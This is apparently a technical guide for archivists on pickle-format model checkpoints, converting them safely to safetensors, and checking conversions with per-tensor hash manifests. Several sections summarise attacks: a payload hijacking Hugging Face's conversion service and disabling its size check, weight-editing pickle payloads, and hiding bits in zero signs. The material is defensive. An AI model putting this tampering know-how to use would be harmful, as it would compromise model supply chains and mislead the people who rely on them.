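An ONNX file describes the model's calculations as well as its weights, so a researcher can run it without the laboratory's Python code. This is useful in an archive, but it also gives the file some control over what the computer does. *PickleBall* notes that an attacker could abuse some ONNX operations in certain settings, although nobody has observed a real attack. Large ONNX models keep their weights in separate files because of the 2 GB limit, which Hugging Face attributes to Protocol Buffers. These can be safetensors files if the researcher uses the add-on described in onnx-safetensors' *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io*.

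Large training runs spread a model over many processors, and each processor saves its own part. PyTorch's distributed checkpoint is a folder of `.distcp` data files plus an index called `.metadata`, which records where each piece of each tensor is. The index is a pickle file, and in the PyTorch 2.6 source code, the standard reader opens it with Python's unrestricted `pickle.load`.

Neither the restricted mode of `torch.load` nor the environment variable that forces it on applies to that step. A scanner that chooses files by their extension may skip `.metadata`. An archivist should treat the index as pickle unless someone has checked the code of the PyTorch version that wrote it. DeepSpeed, another library for large training runs, saves its files with `torch.save`, so they also contain pickle.

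### From one company's project to a shared standard

The first release listed by the safetensors library's developers, Patry, Georges and De Kok, is dated September 22, 2022. Safety and speed were both reasons to adopt the format. A program can read one tensor from a safetensors file without reading the rest, which helps when several processors each need part of a model. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, the large language model BLOOM took ten minutes to load onto eight processors from ordinary PyTorch files and 45 seconds from safetensors.

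After the audit, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the image-generation company Stability AI began moving towards safetensors as their default format for saved models. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* also lists users outside the PyTorch world, including Apple's machine-learning library MLX and PaddleNLP, a language library for the Chinese framework PaddlePaddle. Several independent programs can now read the files, which makes them less likely to become unreadable.

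On April 8, 2026, safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and repository, while Hugging Face's two core maintainers still run the project day to day. The files and the software's commands stayed the same. The main benefit for an archive is that the format's future depends less on one company.

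Hugging Face also announced that it was working with PyTorch's developers to let PyTorch save models with safetensors. PyTorch can now open safetensors files, but its current manual still gives pickle as the default for both saving and loading. PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, a progress report from mid-2026, lists faster saving and loading for safetensors, along with support for Python 3.14 and new number types, but doesn't mention a change to that default.

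The library reached version 0.8.0 in June 2026, and a test release of 0.9.0 followed in September. Its core file has grown to nearly 900 lines, including comments but excluding tests, though Hugging Face's documentation still lists about 400. One person can still review that much code. The documentation lists 210,000 lines for HDF5, an older scientific format that TensorFlow models often use.

### How many popular models still use pickle?

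Two studies have counted pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories, with very different results.

| | *PickleBall* | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories covered | Any age, measured in March 2025 | Created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Monthly downloads required | At least 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Number of repositories | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| Share with any pickle file | 44.9% | 9.3% |
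| Share with only pickle | 21% | Not given |
| How the team identified pickle | File extensions | File extensions, then Hugging Face's scan results or a direct check |

The 45% and 9% figures are about a year apart, but they cover different groups of repositories, so they don't establish a decline. *PickleBall* included repositories from the years when pickle was the usual choice, and many of those are still popular. Qin and colleagues included only repositories created from July 2025 onward. Even if the share among new repositories had been 9% for several years, older ones could have kept the overall figure near 45%.

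The difference in method probably matters much less. Only about 6% of the files that Qin and colleagues suspected from their extensions turned out not to need pickle, so counting by extension alone would give a somewhat high total, but not close to five times too high.

The low figure for new repositories suggests that most people who publish popular models now choose another format. To measure the change, someone would have to repeat the *PickleBall* count today, or apply Qin and colleagues' method to repositories from earlier years.

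The 21% figure is also uncertain, because *PickleBall* elsewhere mentions 4,553 repositories with only pickle models, which would be 27% of 16,661. The higher count may include repositories from the study's earlier measurements, but the paper does not explain the difference.

*PickleBall* reports 2.1 billion monthly downloads of pickle repositories in March 2025. About 1.7 billion of these, or four in five, were from repositories that also offered safetensors. The survey counted downloads by repository, so many of these users may never have opened a pickle file. Repositories with only pickle had more than 400 million downloads. The total had risen from 500 million two years earlier, partly because the survey grew from 2,296 repositories to 16,661.

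When publishers convert a model to safetensors, they often leave the pickle version in place for people with older software. An archive that copies the repository gets both versions, and a researcher could later open the pickle version by mistake. The two may also hold different weights, since someone could have updated only one of them.

Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer*, so each survey's sample amounts to less than 1% of the site. Neither survey covers laboratories' private checkpoints, including those saved during training. The older public models available only as pickle in March 2025 included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

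## How can a pickle checkpoint be converted without running its code, and what is left out?

Most converters turn a pickle checkpoint into a safetensors file by loading the checkpoint and saving its tensors. If the converter loads with ordinary pickle, any malicious code in the checkpoint runs during the conversion. An archivist can avoid this for many checkpoints by using PyTorch's restricted loader or a program that reads the pickle instructions without executing them. The converted copy is usually enough to run the model if the model's code and settings survive, but it leaves out other parts of the checkpoint, including much of what a laboratory needs to resume training.

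Some converters come with warnings about the loading step. The instructions for *bin_to_safetensors.py*, a script on Hugging Face, say to use it only on checkpoints from trusted sources. *Safe and Stable Ckpt2Safetensors Conversion Tool GUI*, a page for a converter aimed at users of image models, recommends scanning the file first or converting it online. For a time, Hugging Face also encouraged its users to convert online, which moves the danger to someone else's computer.

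### The conversion script and the hosted service

When Dahlgren and colleagues audited safetensors in 2023, Hugging Face's conversion script called `torch.load` without the restricted `weights_only` mode. They advised the company to turn that mode on or remove the script in the long term, but it at first added only a warning and a confirmation prompt. The auditors did not rate the finding's severity because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers.

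Hugging Face ran the conversion on its own computers as a public service. Anyone could enter the name of a public model on a web page, even if the model belonged to someone else. The service converted the model, and a bot called SFconvertbot opened a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner could accept or reject. An earlier version of Hugging Face's script displayed a prompt suggesting this service, or another hosted one, to people who did not trust a file. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a library of image-generation models, said that a bad file would then cause trouble for Hugging Face instead of the user's computer, and that the company was equipped to deal with it.

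In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attack on the converter could also affect users. The company's researchers added a payload to AlexNet, an older image model, and tested it on their own copy of the converter. They then submitted a malicious model to the real service, which ran the payload and opened a pull request as usual. The payload also contacted a server outside Hugging Face, so an attacker could have sent stolen data out the same way.

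The payload could access the bot's token. An attacker could have used the token to propose changes to any repository on the site as an official Hugging Face bot. The researchers did not leak the token, and they told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing.

HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service to test whether a payload could outlast the conversion that started it. The payload did, and it was still active after the page was reloaded. On the real service, one malicious model might therefore have altered every model that other people converted afterwards, and might also have stolen the tokens of users who were converting private models. HiddenLayer did not test this part of the attack on the real service.

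The converter had a safeguard that stopped a conversion if the new file was more than 1% larger than the old one. This check ran in the same program that had loaded the malicious file, so the researchers' payload was able to switch it off. A payload could interfere in the same way with any other test in that program, including the script's comparison of the old and new tensors.

SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by the time of HiddenLayer's article, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. One was to a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model, but asked whether someone might already have misused the service.

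Hugging Face's hosted script now loads files with `weights_only` turned on. This blocks the kind of payload HiddenLayer used, as long as the service runs a version of PyTorch without the two known flaws in that mode. An archive may still hold safetensors files that the service's conversion bot made before the change. If the pickle originals are available, an archivist can convert them again and check whether the tensors match.

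A converter can also run an attacker's code for reasons unrelated to pickle. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in a function that converts checkpoints of SEW, a speech model. The function executed text as Python code without properly checking it, so converting a malicious checkpoint could run an attacker's code. Zero Day Initiative, which reports software flaws to their makers, submitted this one in October 2025, and the vendor rejected the report in November. A restricted loader would probably not stop such an attack, because the text is harmless until the converter executes it.

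### Loading with restrictions

For an ordinary state dict, the archivist can load the checkpoint with `weights_only` on a machine with no network connection, then save the tensors as safetensors. PyTorch should be current because of the flaws in earlier versions, and the machine should be offline in case the current version has flaws that nobody has reported yet. This route is the least likely to misread a file because it uses PyTorch's own code to assemble the tensors.

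The restricted loader refuses most whole model objects and some state dicts. An archivist who knows little about such a file's history has a safer option than loosening the restriction.

### Reading the pickle as data

A program can read `data.pkl` the way a scanner does, without importing or calling anything, and use the information there to copy the numbers out of the storages. Several programs already do this, including pt-loader, a converter written in Rust that also works from Python.

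The source code of pt-loader version 0.1.1 includes a small test file with one 2 by 2 tensor, `layer.weight`, which holds 1, 2, 3 and 4. The pickle instructions for it contain:

| Part of the instructions | Value in the test file |
|---|---|
| Function to call | `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, from PyTorch's module `torch._utils` |
| Storage | Key `0`, 32-bit floating point, 4 numbers, on the CPU |
| Offset (where the tensor starts in the storage) | 0 |
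| Shape | 2 rows, 2 columns |
| Stride (steps to the next row and the next column) | 2 and 1 |

PyTorch would import the function and call it with the other values. A parser like pt-loader only writes down the function's name. It recognises that name as one of the few that build tensors, so it treats the other values as a description of a tensor and opens `data/0` to fetch the numbers. If both rows and columns count from 0, the number in row *i* and column *j* starts at byte

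(offset + *i* × row step + *j* × column step) × bytes per number.

For row 1, column 0, this gives (0 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 1) × 4 = 8, and the four bytes starting there hold the number 3.

A second test file references `os.system` instead. The test passes only if pt-loader stops with an error. The command cannot run because pt-loader cannot call Python functions named in a file.

This method also prevents Sleepy Pickle attacks, in which a payload edits the weights in memory. Because the payload never runs, the tool either rejects the file or copies the unedited weights from the storages.

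These parsers have their own weaknesses, and pt-loader illustrates several:

- Version 0.1.1 accepts only PyTorch's ZIP layout and rejects files in the older one, although other parsers can read it.
- The default limits in pt-loader version 0.1.3 are 4 GiB for the file, 1 GiB for each tensor and 4,096 tensors. They stop a hostile file from using up the computer's memory, but GPT-2-XL, at about 6 GB, would need a higher limit.
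- Version 0.1.1 turns 16-bit floating-point numbers into 32-bit ones. Each 16-bit number has an exact 32-bit equivalent, so the values stay the same, but the tensors take up twice the space and their hashes no longer match the original bytes.
- By default, version 0.1.3 refuses tensors whose numbers are not stored row by row. Version 0.1.1 has the same check, but if a user turns it off, the program copies the bytes in storage order and ignores the stride. A square matrix stored column by column would come out with its rows and columns swapped, and the numbers of a 2 by 3 matrix would end up in the wrong places.

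The pt-loader developers also warn that the tool's behaviour may change without notice during the 0.1 series, so an archive that uses it should keep a copy of the exact version with the converted files.

Archives could also use anamnesis, another Rust library, which supports about 36 pickle opcodes, has an approved list, and converts checkpoints to safetensors, losslessly according to its developers. It can also list the tensors in a file after reading only the ZIP directory and `data.pkl`, which would help an archive survey thousands of large checkpoints. Another option, ztensor, recognises the same rebuilding function as pt-loader. The *pickle.rs* file in candle_core, part of the Rust machine-learning library Candle, contains "just enough pickle support" to read PyTorch checkpoints.

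Any of these programs could interpret an unusual file differently from PyTorch. For instance, if a ZIP file contains two entries called `data/0`, one program might read the first and another the second. An attacker could use such a difference to make the archive's converted copy contain a different model from the one PyTorch loads. A parser should therefore reject any ambiguous file, and it should run on an isolated machine in case a malformed file exploits a bug in it.

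### Loading everything on a disposable machine

Some files, such as a whole model object whose class rebuilds itself in an unusual way, can be loaded only with ordinary pickle. The archivist can load them in a virtual machine that has the model's original code and the version of PyTorch it needs. The machine should have no network connection, passwords or access tokens, and should hold a copy of the checkpoint rather than the original. After loading the model and saving its state dict as safetensors, the archivist copies out the new file and deletes the machine.

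This protects the archive's other computers, but the tensors still can't be trusted, because a payload may have edited the weights before the archivist saves them. The payload could also replace the saving function, as HiddenLayer's researchers considered doing on the conversion service, so that the saved numbers differ from those in memory. Saving as safetensors removes any payload, even a Sticky Pickle one, but keeps any changes it made to the weights.

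Comparing the new tensors with the original storages on a different machine gives better evidence that the conversion preserved the weights than testing the model on the machine that converted it. The payload could interfere with tests on that machine or do nothing harmful while they run.

Fewer files may need to be loaded without restrictions than the restricted loader's refusals suggest, because a parser can represent a custom Python object as plain data: its class name, the arguments used to create it, and its attributes. Version 0.1.1 of pt-loader has a test that does this with a YOLO detection model, and the manual for version 0.1.4 uses a YOLO file as its example. An archivist should try such a parser before loading a whole model object without restrictions.

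All three routes preserve edits made with PyTorch's own functions, so if two tensors were swapped in `data.pkl`, the converted copy will have the same swap.

### Tensors with two names

Two names in a PyTorch model can refer to the same tensor. For example, many language models use the same matrix for the embedding, which turns pieces of input text into numbers, and the output layer.

Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* gives the example of a model that uses one layer twice, under the names `a` and `b`. The layer has 10,100 numbers (100 × 100 weights and 100 biases). The state dict lists four names (`a.weight`, `a.bias`, `b.weight` and `b.bias`), but PyTorch writes the numbers only once, so the file is about 41 kB instead of 80 kB.

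Safetensors doesn't allow tensors to overlap, so a converter has to drop the duplicate names or write the numbers twice. Hugging Face's hosted script drops `b.weight` and `b.bias`, and adds a note to the header:

```
"__metadata__": {"format": "pt", "b.weight": "a.weight", "b.bias": "a.bias"}
```

The safetensors function `load_model` can load this file correctly because it checks the model and detects that `a` and `b` are the same layer. PyTorch's usual `load_state_dict` reports the two dropped names as missing. Version 0.1.1 of pt-loader instead copies the numbers separately for each name. All four names are kept, but nothing in the tensors shows that `a` and `b` were the same layer.

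Running the model gives the same result either way, provided that both layers receive the right numbers. Training does not. Take a model that multiplies its input by a weight *w* twice, with *w* = 3 and an input of 1. The output is 9. Suppose that training tries to lower the output, with a learning rate of 0.1:

- If the two uses share one weight, the slope is 2*w* = 6. The weight falls by 0.6 to 2.4, and the output becomes 5.76.
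- If they are separate weights, the slope for each is 3. Each falls by 0.3 to 2.7, and the output becomes 7.29.

The two models differ after one step. The separate weights stay equal to each other in this example, but in a real model they would normally drift apart. Someone who still has the model's code avoids the problem because the code sets up the sharing again, but someone rebuilding a lost model from its tensor names might not know that the layers shared weights.

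The note in the header helps, but Hugging Face's *Torch API*, a manual page for the safetensors functions, cautions that such notes are not enough to recover the whole sharing structure. Suppose that `a` is a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and `b` is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The script keeps `a` and writes the note `"b": "a"`, which doesn't mention the swap. A researcher who followed the note would give `b` the same rows as `a` instead of (1, 3) and (2, 4).

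The version of the script from before the switch to `weights_only` left no notes. It treated tensors as duplicates if their numbers started at the same place in memory, and kept only the first. If a checkpoint listed the first row of a matrix before the matrix itself, the script could keep the row and discard the matrix. An archive should check files from that period for missing names.

An archive can fully preserve how tensors share storage by recording the storage key, offset, shape and stride for each tensor name. A parser already has to read these from `data.pkl`, so saving them in a text file next to the converted copy takes little extra work.

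### Views and memory layout

Hugging Face's other example is a view, a tensor that uses only part of a storage. A program creates a 100 by 100 matrix and saves just its first row. The row's 100 numbers need only 400 bytes, but PyTorch writes the whole storage of 10,000 numbers, making the file about 41 kB. Hugging Face's script copies the row into a new storage before saving, so the converted file leaves out the other 9,900 numbers.

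The model never used those numbers, so it runs and trains as before without them. They could still interest a historian. If a laboratory shortened a model's vocabulary by slicing its embedding matrix, for example, the unused part of the storage might hold the entries for the removed words. The unused numbers could also be private data that the laboratory never meant to release. Hugging Face's script refuses to convert a file if several tensors overlap and none of them covers the whole storage.

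Safetensors also requires each tensor's numbers to be stored row by row, so converters rearrange any tensors that aren't. Hugging Face notes that this does not affect the model's correctness but can affect its speed if the original layout was chosen for performance.

### Training state and Python objects

A checkpoint saved partway through training often holds much more than the model's weights. If the checkpoint has an entry called `state_dict`, Hugging Face's script keeps only that entry. *bin_to_safetensors.py* similarly leaves out the optimiser, the part of the training software that calculates how to adjust each weight.

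Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. At the same precision, these add 12 GB to a model with 6 GB of weights. A laboratory could restart training without them, but the next steps would differ from those in the original run. The checkpoint may also hold the random-number state, which determines things like the order of the training examples. Without it, nobody can replay the rest of the run exactly.

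The optimiser's running averages are tensors, so an archive can put them in a second safetensors file. It must also record which averages belong to which weights. PyTorch's optimisers normally identify weights by position (0, 1, 2), but the safetensors library sorts tensors as it writes them. Sorting by name puts `h.10` before `h.2`, so the positions no longer match. The archive can solve this by saving a list of the weights in their original order.

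Some training checkpoints contain a second set of weights, averaged over many steps, which laboratories often prefer for actual use. A converter that takes only one set could preserve the wrong one. Version 0.1.3 of pt-loader has settings for exporting several groups of tensors to separate files.

A whole model object also has attributes that are not tensors. An image model may store a list that links its outputs to words. Without the list, a researcher would know that the model had found an object of type 16, but not that type 16 means "dog". The object can also record the number of layers, other settings, and which layers the laboratory had frozen during training. pt-loader saves much of this information as text in a YAML file, a simple format for names and values, so the archive can keep it without loading the object.

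The instructions for ordinary tensors record which device held each storage, so a name like `cuda:5` suggests that the machine had at least six graphics processors. Any payload in the file is also historical evidence, and a safetensors copy will not include it.

### Number types that do not fit

Safetensors supports the number types in most checkpoints, but not every kind of PyTorch tensor. The *Torch API* page specifies that tensors must be dense. This excludes sparse tensors, which store only nonzero values and their positions.

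PyTorch's quantised tensors are also difficult to convert. They store small whole numbers, and the instructions in `data.pkl` supply a scale and a zero point for turning these into the real weights. If the stored number is 130, the zero point is 128 and the scale is 0.05, the weight is (130 − 128) × 0.05 = 0.1. A converter that copied only the storage would save 130 but lose the scale and zero point. The archive can store the whole numbers as an ordinary tensor, with the scale and zero point beside it, but a researcher will need instructions for calculating the weights from them.

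The table summarises how each loss affects later work if the archive keeps only the converted copy and makes no extra records.

| What conversion drops or changes | Running the model | Resuming training | Studying its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing between tensors | No effect if both names get the right numbers | Changes the training unless the code restores the sharing | Hides which layers were shared |
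| Stored numbers outside any named tensor | No effect | No effect | May lose traces of an earlier or larger model |
| Memory layout | May change the speed | May change the speed | Loses a minor technical detail |
| Optimiser state and step counts | No effect | Prevents an exact continuation | Loses evidence of how training was going |
| Random-number state | Usually no effect | Prevents an exact replay | Prevents an exact replay |
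| A second, averaged set of weights | May leave only the less useful set | May prevent an exact continuation | Loses one version of the model |
| Python objects, labels and settings | Can make the model hard to run or its outputs hard to interpret | Can make training hard to set up again | Loses part of the design |
| Sparse or quantised tensors | Can stop the model from working | Can stop training from working | Loses how the laboratory stored the weights |
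| Device names, the order of tensors and any payload | No effect on a clean model | Without the order, optimiser state is hard to match to weights | Loses evidence about the hardware or an attack |

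## How can an archive check that conversion preserved the weights?

A conversion has preserved the weights if the copy holds the same tensors as the original, with the same names, number types (dtypes) and shapes, and if each tensor's bytes match once both are in the same order. An archivist can check this by making a tensor manifest for each file, which lists every tensor's name, dtype, shape and a hash of its bytes, and comparing the two manifests. The manifest does not depend on the file format, so a PyTorch file and a safetensors file that hold the same tensors have the same manifest.

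Comparing file hashes cannot show whether conversion preserved the weights. The original is a ZIP file with pickle instructions, and the copy begins with a JSON header, so their hashes differ even after a perfect conversion. Comparing file sizes is not much more useful, because PyTorch adds padding so that each entry's data starts at a multiple of 64 bytes, and it may also write numbers that no tensor uses.

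### Building a tensor manifest

Different formats can arrange the same numbers differently, so the archive has to choose one arrangement and apply it to every file. These steps would work:

1. Put each tensor's numbers in order row by row, with the least significant byte of each number first, as safetensors does.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of those bytes.
3. Write a line with the tensor's name, dtype, shape and hash.
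4. Sort the lines by name.
5. Hash the sorted list.

Take a model with two small tensors of different types:

| Name | Dtype | Shape | Numbers | Bytes to hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `weight` | F32 | 2 by 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | `00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40 00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40` |
| `bias` | F16 | 2 | 0.5, −1 | `00 38 00 BC` |

The manifest has two lines. A real one would have 64 hexadecimal characters in place of each description:

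```
["bias", "F16", [2], "SHA-256 of the 4 bytes"]
["weight", "F32", [2, 2], "SHA-256 of the 16 bytes"]
```

The list must include the dtype and shape because the bytes alone do not determine them. The 16 bytes of `weight` could also be read as a list of four numbers, or as four 32-bit whole numbers. Hashing the whole list gives the archive one short value for the model's weights. Two archives with copies in different formats could compare these values without exchanging the models.

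For a safetensors file, Python's standard library is enough:

```
import hashlib, json, struct

def unique(pairs):
    if len(dict(pairs)) != len(pairs):
        raise ValueError("repeated name in header")
    return dict(pairs)

with open("model.safetensors", "rb") as f:
    n = struct.unpack("<Q", f.read(8))[0]
    header = json.loads(f.read(n), object_pairs_hook=unique)
    header.pop("__metadata__", None)
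    lines = []
    for name, t in sorted(header.items()):
        start, end = t["data_offsets"]
        f.seek(8 + n + start)
        digest = hashlib.sha256(f.read(end - start)).hexdigest()
        lines.append(json.dumps([name, t["dtype"], t["shape"], digest]))

manifest = "\n".join(lines) + "\n"
print(manifest + hashlib.sha256(manifest.encode()).hexdigest())
```

A PyTorch file takes more work because `data.pkl` specifies how to read each tensor from its storage. Suppose a storage holds 1, 2, 3, 4, and `data.pkl` gives a step of 1 to the next row and 2 to the next column. The tensor's rows are then (1, 3) and (2, 4), so the program has to hash the numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. If the `byteorder` entry is "big", the program must also reverse the bytes of each number. Finally, it translates PyTorch's type names into the manifest's, for example `HalfStorage` into F16.

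### What Hugging Face's script compares

Hugging Face's conversion script has its own checks, but they cover much less. An earlier version compares the sizes of the original and converted files, then reloads the converted file and compares its tensors with those in memory. If the model uses Hugging Face's Transformers library, that version also runs a test input.

The size check only flags copies that are too large, so any smaller copy passes, even a 3 GB copy of a 6 GB checkpoint.

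After loading and trimming the checkpoint and saving the copy, the script uses PyTorch's `torch.equal` to compare the tensors stored under each name in the copy and the trimmed checkpoint. This is a reasonable test of whether safetensors wrote and read the numbers correctly, but it does not cover loading or trimming. If the script dropped a tensor by mistake during those steps, that tensor is missing from both sides and the check passes.

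Comparing the converted copy with the weights in memory doesn't detect tampering either. If a payload edits the weights during loading, the copy will contain the same edits, so the two will match.

For a Transformers model, the script loads the safetensors copy twice and compares the outputs of the two resulting models. The variable names, `pt_model` and `sf_model`, suggest that one model comes from the original PyTorch file, but both loading commands point to the same temporary folder, which contains only the settings and the safetensors copy. The comparison can still reveal a missing matrix, because Transformers normally fills in missing weights with random numbers, which would make the two models' outputs differ. It cannot reveal a wrong number in the copy, because both models would load the same wrong number.

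A user's copy of a later version, also on Hugging Face, still has the size check and the `torch.equal` comparison.

### Equal numbers with different bytes

Even on a clean machine with every tensor present, `torch.equal` is the wrong test for an archive because it compares numbers rather than bytes. Positive and negative zero have different bits but count as equal, so the test misses a change from one to the other. NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as 0 ÷ 0, does not equal itself, so the test fails on two identical copies of a tensor that contains it.

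| 32-bit value in the original | 32-bit value in the copy | Same bytes? | Equal as numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (`3F800000`) | 1.0 (`3F800000`) | Yes | Yes |
| +0.0 (`00000000`) | −0.0 (`80000000`) | No | Yes |
| NaN (`7FC00000`) | NaN (`7FC00000`) | Yes | No |
| NaN (`7FC00000`) | a different NaN (`7FC00001`) | No | No |

The table shows the bits with the sign first. A safetensors file stores each value's bytes in reverse order, so −0.0 is stored as `00 00 00 80`.

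The script would therefore reject a perfect copy of any checkpoint that contains a NaN. Such checkpoints can come from training runs that went wrong, which a historian of the field may particularly want to study. The copy would still be a valid safetensors file, because Dahlgren and colleagues found that safetensors does not check for NaN or infinity.

The sign of a zero seldom affects what a model does, but it can carry one bit of information. In a model pruned by setting many weights to zero, a million zeros could hold 125,000 bytes of hidden data, and `torch.equal` would not detect the change if someone added or erased that data.

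An archivist can avoid both problems by comparing hashes or, in PyTorch, by comparing the bits of two 32-bit tensors as integers with `torch.equal(a.view(torch.int32), b.view(torch.int32))`.

Some conversion tools use a looser test. The comparison script in MaxText, a Google library for training language models, checks that the shapes match and then applies NumPy's `allclose`, which ignores differences below a chosen tolerance. With NumPy's default tolerance, 1 and 1.000005 count as a match. This may be good enough for a developer checking whether a model will work in another library, but an attacker could change every weight by a few parts per million and the checkpoint would still pass.

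### A second reader on another machine

A stronger check starts from the original file and uses a program that had no part in the conversion:

1. Hash the original file, then copy it to two machines.
2. Convert it on one machine.
3. On the other machine, make a manifest from the original's storages, using a parser that reads `data.pkl` as data and never loads the checkpoint.
4. Bring over the converted file and make its manifest there too.
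5. Compare the two lists line by line, and investigate every difference.

The separate machine keeps a payload that ran during conversion from interfering with the check, and any weights it edited will have mismatched hashes.

The separate program matters because the same program will repeat its mistakes. Suppose a converter ignores the stride and writes a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. If the archivist uses that converter's parser to make the original's manifest, the parser may swap them again, and the two wrong results will match. An archivist who converts with PyTorch's restricted loader could check the result with one of the Rust parsers, or vice versa. Using a second program would also help expose a ZIP file with two entries called `data/0`, if the two programs read different entries.

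The converted file can also be read with independent readers, such as the Python script above and nx's *safetensors.ml*, which is written in the programming language OCaml. The OCaml reader's list of errors closely follows the reference library's, so the two may share some assumptions despite the different language.

A whole model object is harder to parse because its tensors are in nested dictionaries, one for each layer, and the parser has to join the layer names to get the names that a state dict would have, such as `l0.weight`. If no parser can do this, the archivist can hash each file under `data/` with ordinary tools and look for the same hashes in the copy's manifest. The hashes of an unchanged tensor will match if it uses its whole storage in row order and the original's byte order is "little". This cruder check would reveal weights that a payload had edited, but not two tensors whose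 names had been swapped.

### Accounting for every name and byte

The two manifests often have different numbers of lines after a good conversion, because the converter leaves some things out. The archivist should therefore give every tensor name in the original one of three labels:

- **stored**, if the copy has a line with the same name, dtype, shape and hash
- **alias**, if the copy leaves the name out because another stored tensor contains the same numbers
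- **excluded**, if the archive left it out on purpose, with the reason.

In the earlier example of a layer with two names, `a.weight` and `a.bias` are stored, and `b.weight` and `b.bias` are aliases. The record for each alias should include its offset, shape and stride. When several names cover a whole storage, Hugging Face's saving function keeps the first. Another converter could keep `b` instead, which would swap the stored and alias labels without losing any data.

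The archive must also check that every line in the copy's manifest corresponds to a name in the original. This catches an attacker who hides a ZIP archive in a safetensors file by declaring it as an extra tensor.

The program next counts the bytes that no tensor uses. In one PyTorch example, a five-number tensor is saved with a storage of 999 numbers. At 8 bytes per number, the storage is 7,992 bytes long and the tensor uses 40 of them, which leaves 7,952 unused. The program must count each used byte only once, even if several tensors share it. PyTorch's other example has a tensor of nine numbers and a view of four of them. Subtracting the sizes of both tensors from the storage would give 72 − 72 − 32 = −32 unused bytes, when the right answer is 0.

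An archive should also check that the converted file's header does not repeat a name, which the script above enforces, and that the file ends where the last tensor ends. To meet the second condition, 8 plus the header's length plus the highest offset must equal the file's size in bytes. For the 88-byte file described earlier, 8 + 64 + 16 = 88. The reference library already rejects files that fail either check, but an archive should not rely on the library that wrote a file to confirm that the file is correct.

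### Tracing a mismatch

If the manifests disagree, the pattern often points to the cause:

| What differs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The dtype and hash of every 16-bit tensor | The converter widened the numbers to 32 bits |
| The hash of every tensor, except those with one byte per number | One program misread the byte order |
| The hashes of a few matrices, often with their shapes | One program ignored the stride |
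| Two names have each other's hashes | One program assigned the tensors to the wrong names |
| Names are missing, but the other lines match | The converter dropped duplicates or training state |
| One or a few hashes, with the same dtypes and shapes | Damage to a file, or a payload that edited weights |

The archivist can then compare the numbers in the affected tensors. mlab-sh's *assay*, a scanner for model files, can help when both models are in safetensors format. In one demonstration, its developers multiplied a matrix in the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers by four and compared the altered model with the original. The tool singled out that layer and identified the matrix.

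Without the original for comparison, the same tool flagged two other layers of an unaltered GPT-2 as unusual. Looking at weights alone for signs of editing is much less reliable than comparing them with a known copy.

### Existing schemes

Several tools and proposals already hash tensors separately, but they were not made for comparing a pickle file with its converted copy. The closest is a command-line tool for GGUF files that comes with llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. Its manual, llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash*, explains that a file hash is poorly suited to checking whether the tensors are still the same after someone has updated a file's descriptive data. The tool prints a hash for each tensor and one for the whole model, and can later check a file against the saved list. Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) documents the same options, so the tool is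 easy to install.

According to its source code, llama.cpp's *gguf-hash.cpp*, the tool hashes only the raw bytes and lists each tensor's name but not its dtype or shape. Someone could relabel a 2 by 8 matrix as 4 by 4 without changing any line of the list. The whole-model hash also leaves out the names, so it would stay the same if two tensors swapped names while their data stayed in place. An archive that uses the tool should choose SHA-256, because the default is a faster hash meant for catching accidental errors.

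The UOR Foundation has defined a stricter scheme for GGUF. It sorts the tensors by name, replaces each one's data with its SHA-256 hash, and then hashes the resulting outline of the file. The outline includes the settings and other descriptive data, so changing any of these changes the final hash. This is useful for identifying a GGUF file but not for comparing weights across formats. The scheme's rules are already in their second version, which is a good reason for an archive to give its own rules a version number.

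Two of the schemes aim to work with more than one format. mlab-sh's tool computes a hash for each tensor and a manifest hash that should stay the same if the weights are repacked. In its published example, the tool printed a manifest for GPT-2's safetensors file but none for the pickle file beside it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an internet standard for signing models, with a SHA-256 hash of all the weights in "canonical order" or a tree of hashes for larger models. The proposal does not define that order, so one program might sort the tensors by name while another follows the order in the file, and they would get different hashes for the same weights.

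By contrast, the signing format from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, lists one hash per file, so it cannot by itself link an original to its converted copy. An archive could still use it to protect the results of the check by signing the original, the copy and both manifests as one bundle.

hanfei-fa, a package for the programming language Rust, has documentation that claims no other tool can verify a model at the level of layers or tensors. llama.cpp's tool is a counterexample. So is *ZipLLM* (2025), a storage system that hashes every tensor across whole collections of models to find duplicates. Hashing tensors one by one is thus already practical at scale, and what archives lack is an agreed set of rules that covers old PyTorch files.

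### How long the check takes

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB. At 1 GB per second, hashing it takes 140 seconds. The archivist has to hash both the original's tensors and the copy's, which takes just under five minutes in total. A thousand models of this size would take just over three days on one machine.

Actual hashing speeds vary. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT-2-XL, at about 6 GB, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that slowest rate, the 140 GB model would take about ten minutes per pass. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives a time of several minutes for hashing 100 GB with SHA-256. Reading the 140 GB from a single hard disk could take longer still, almost 12 minutes at 200 MB per second.

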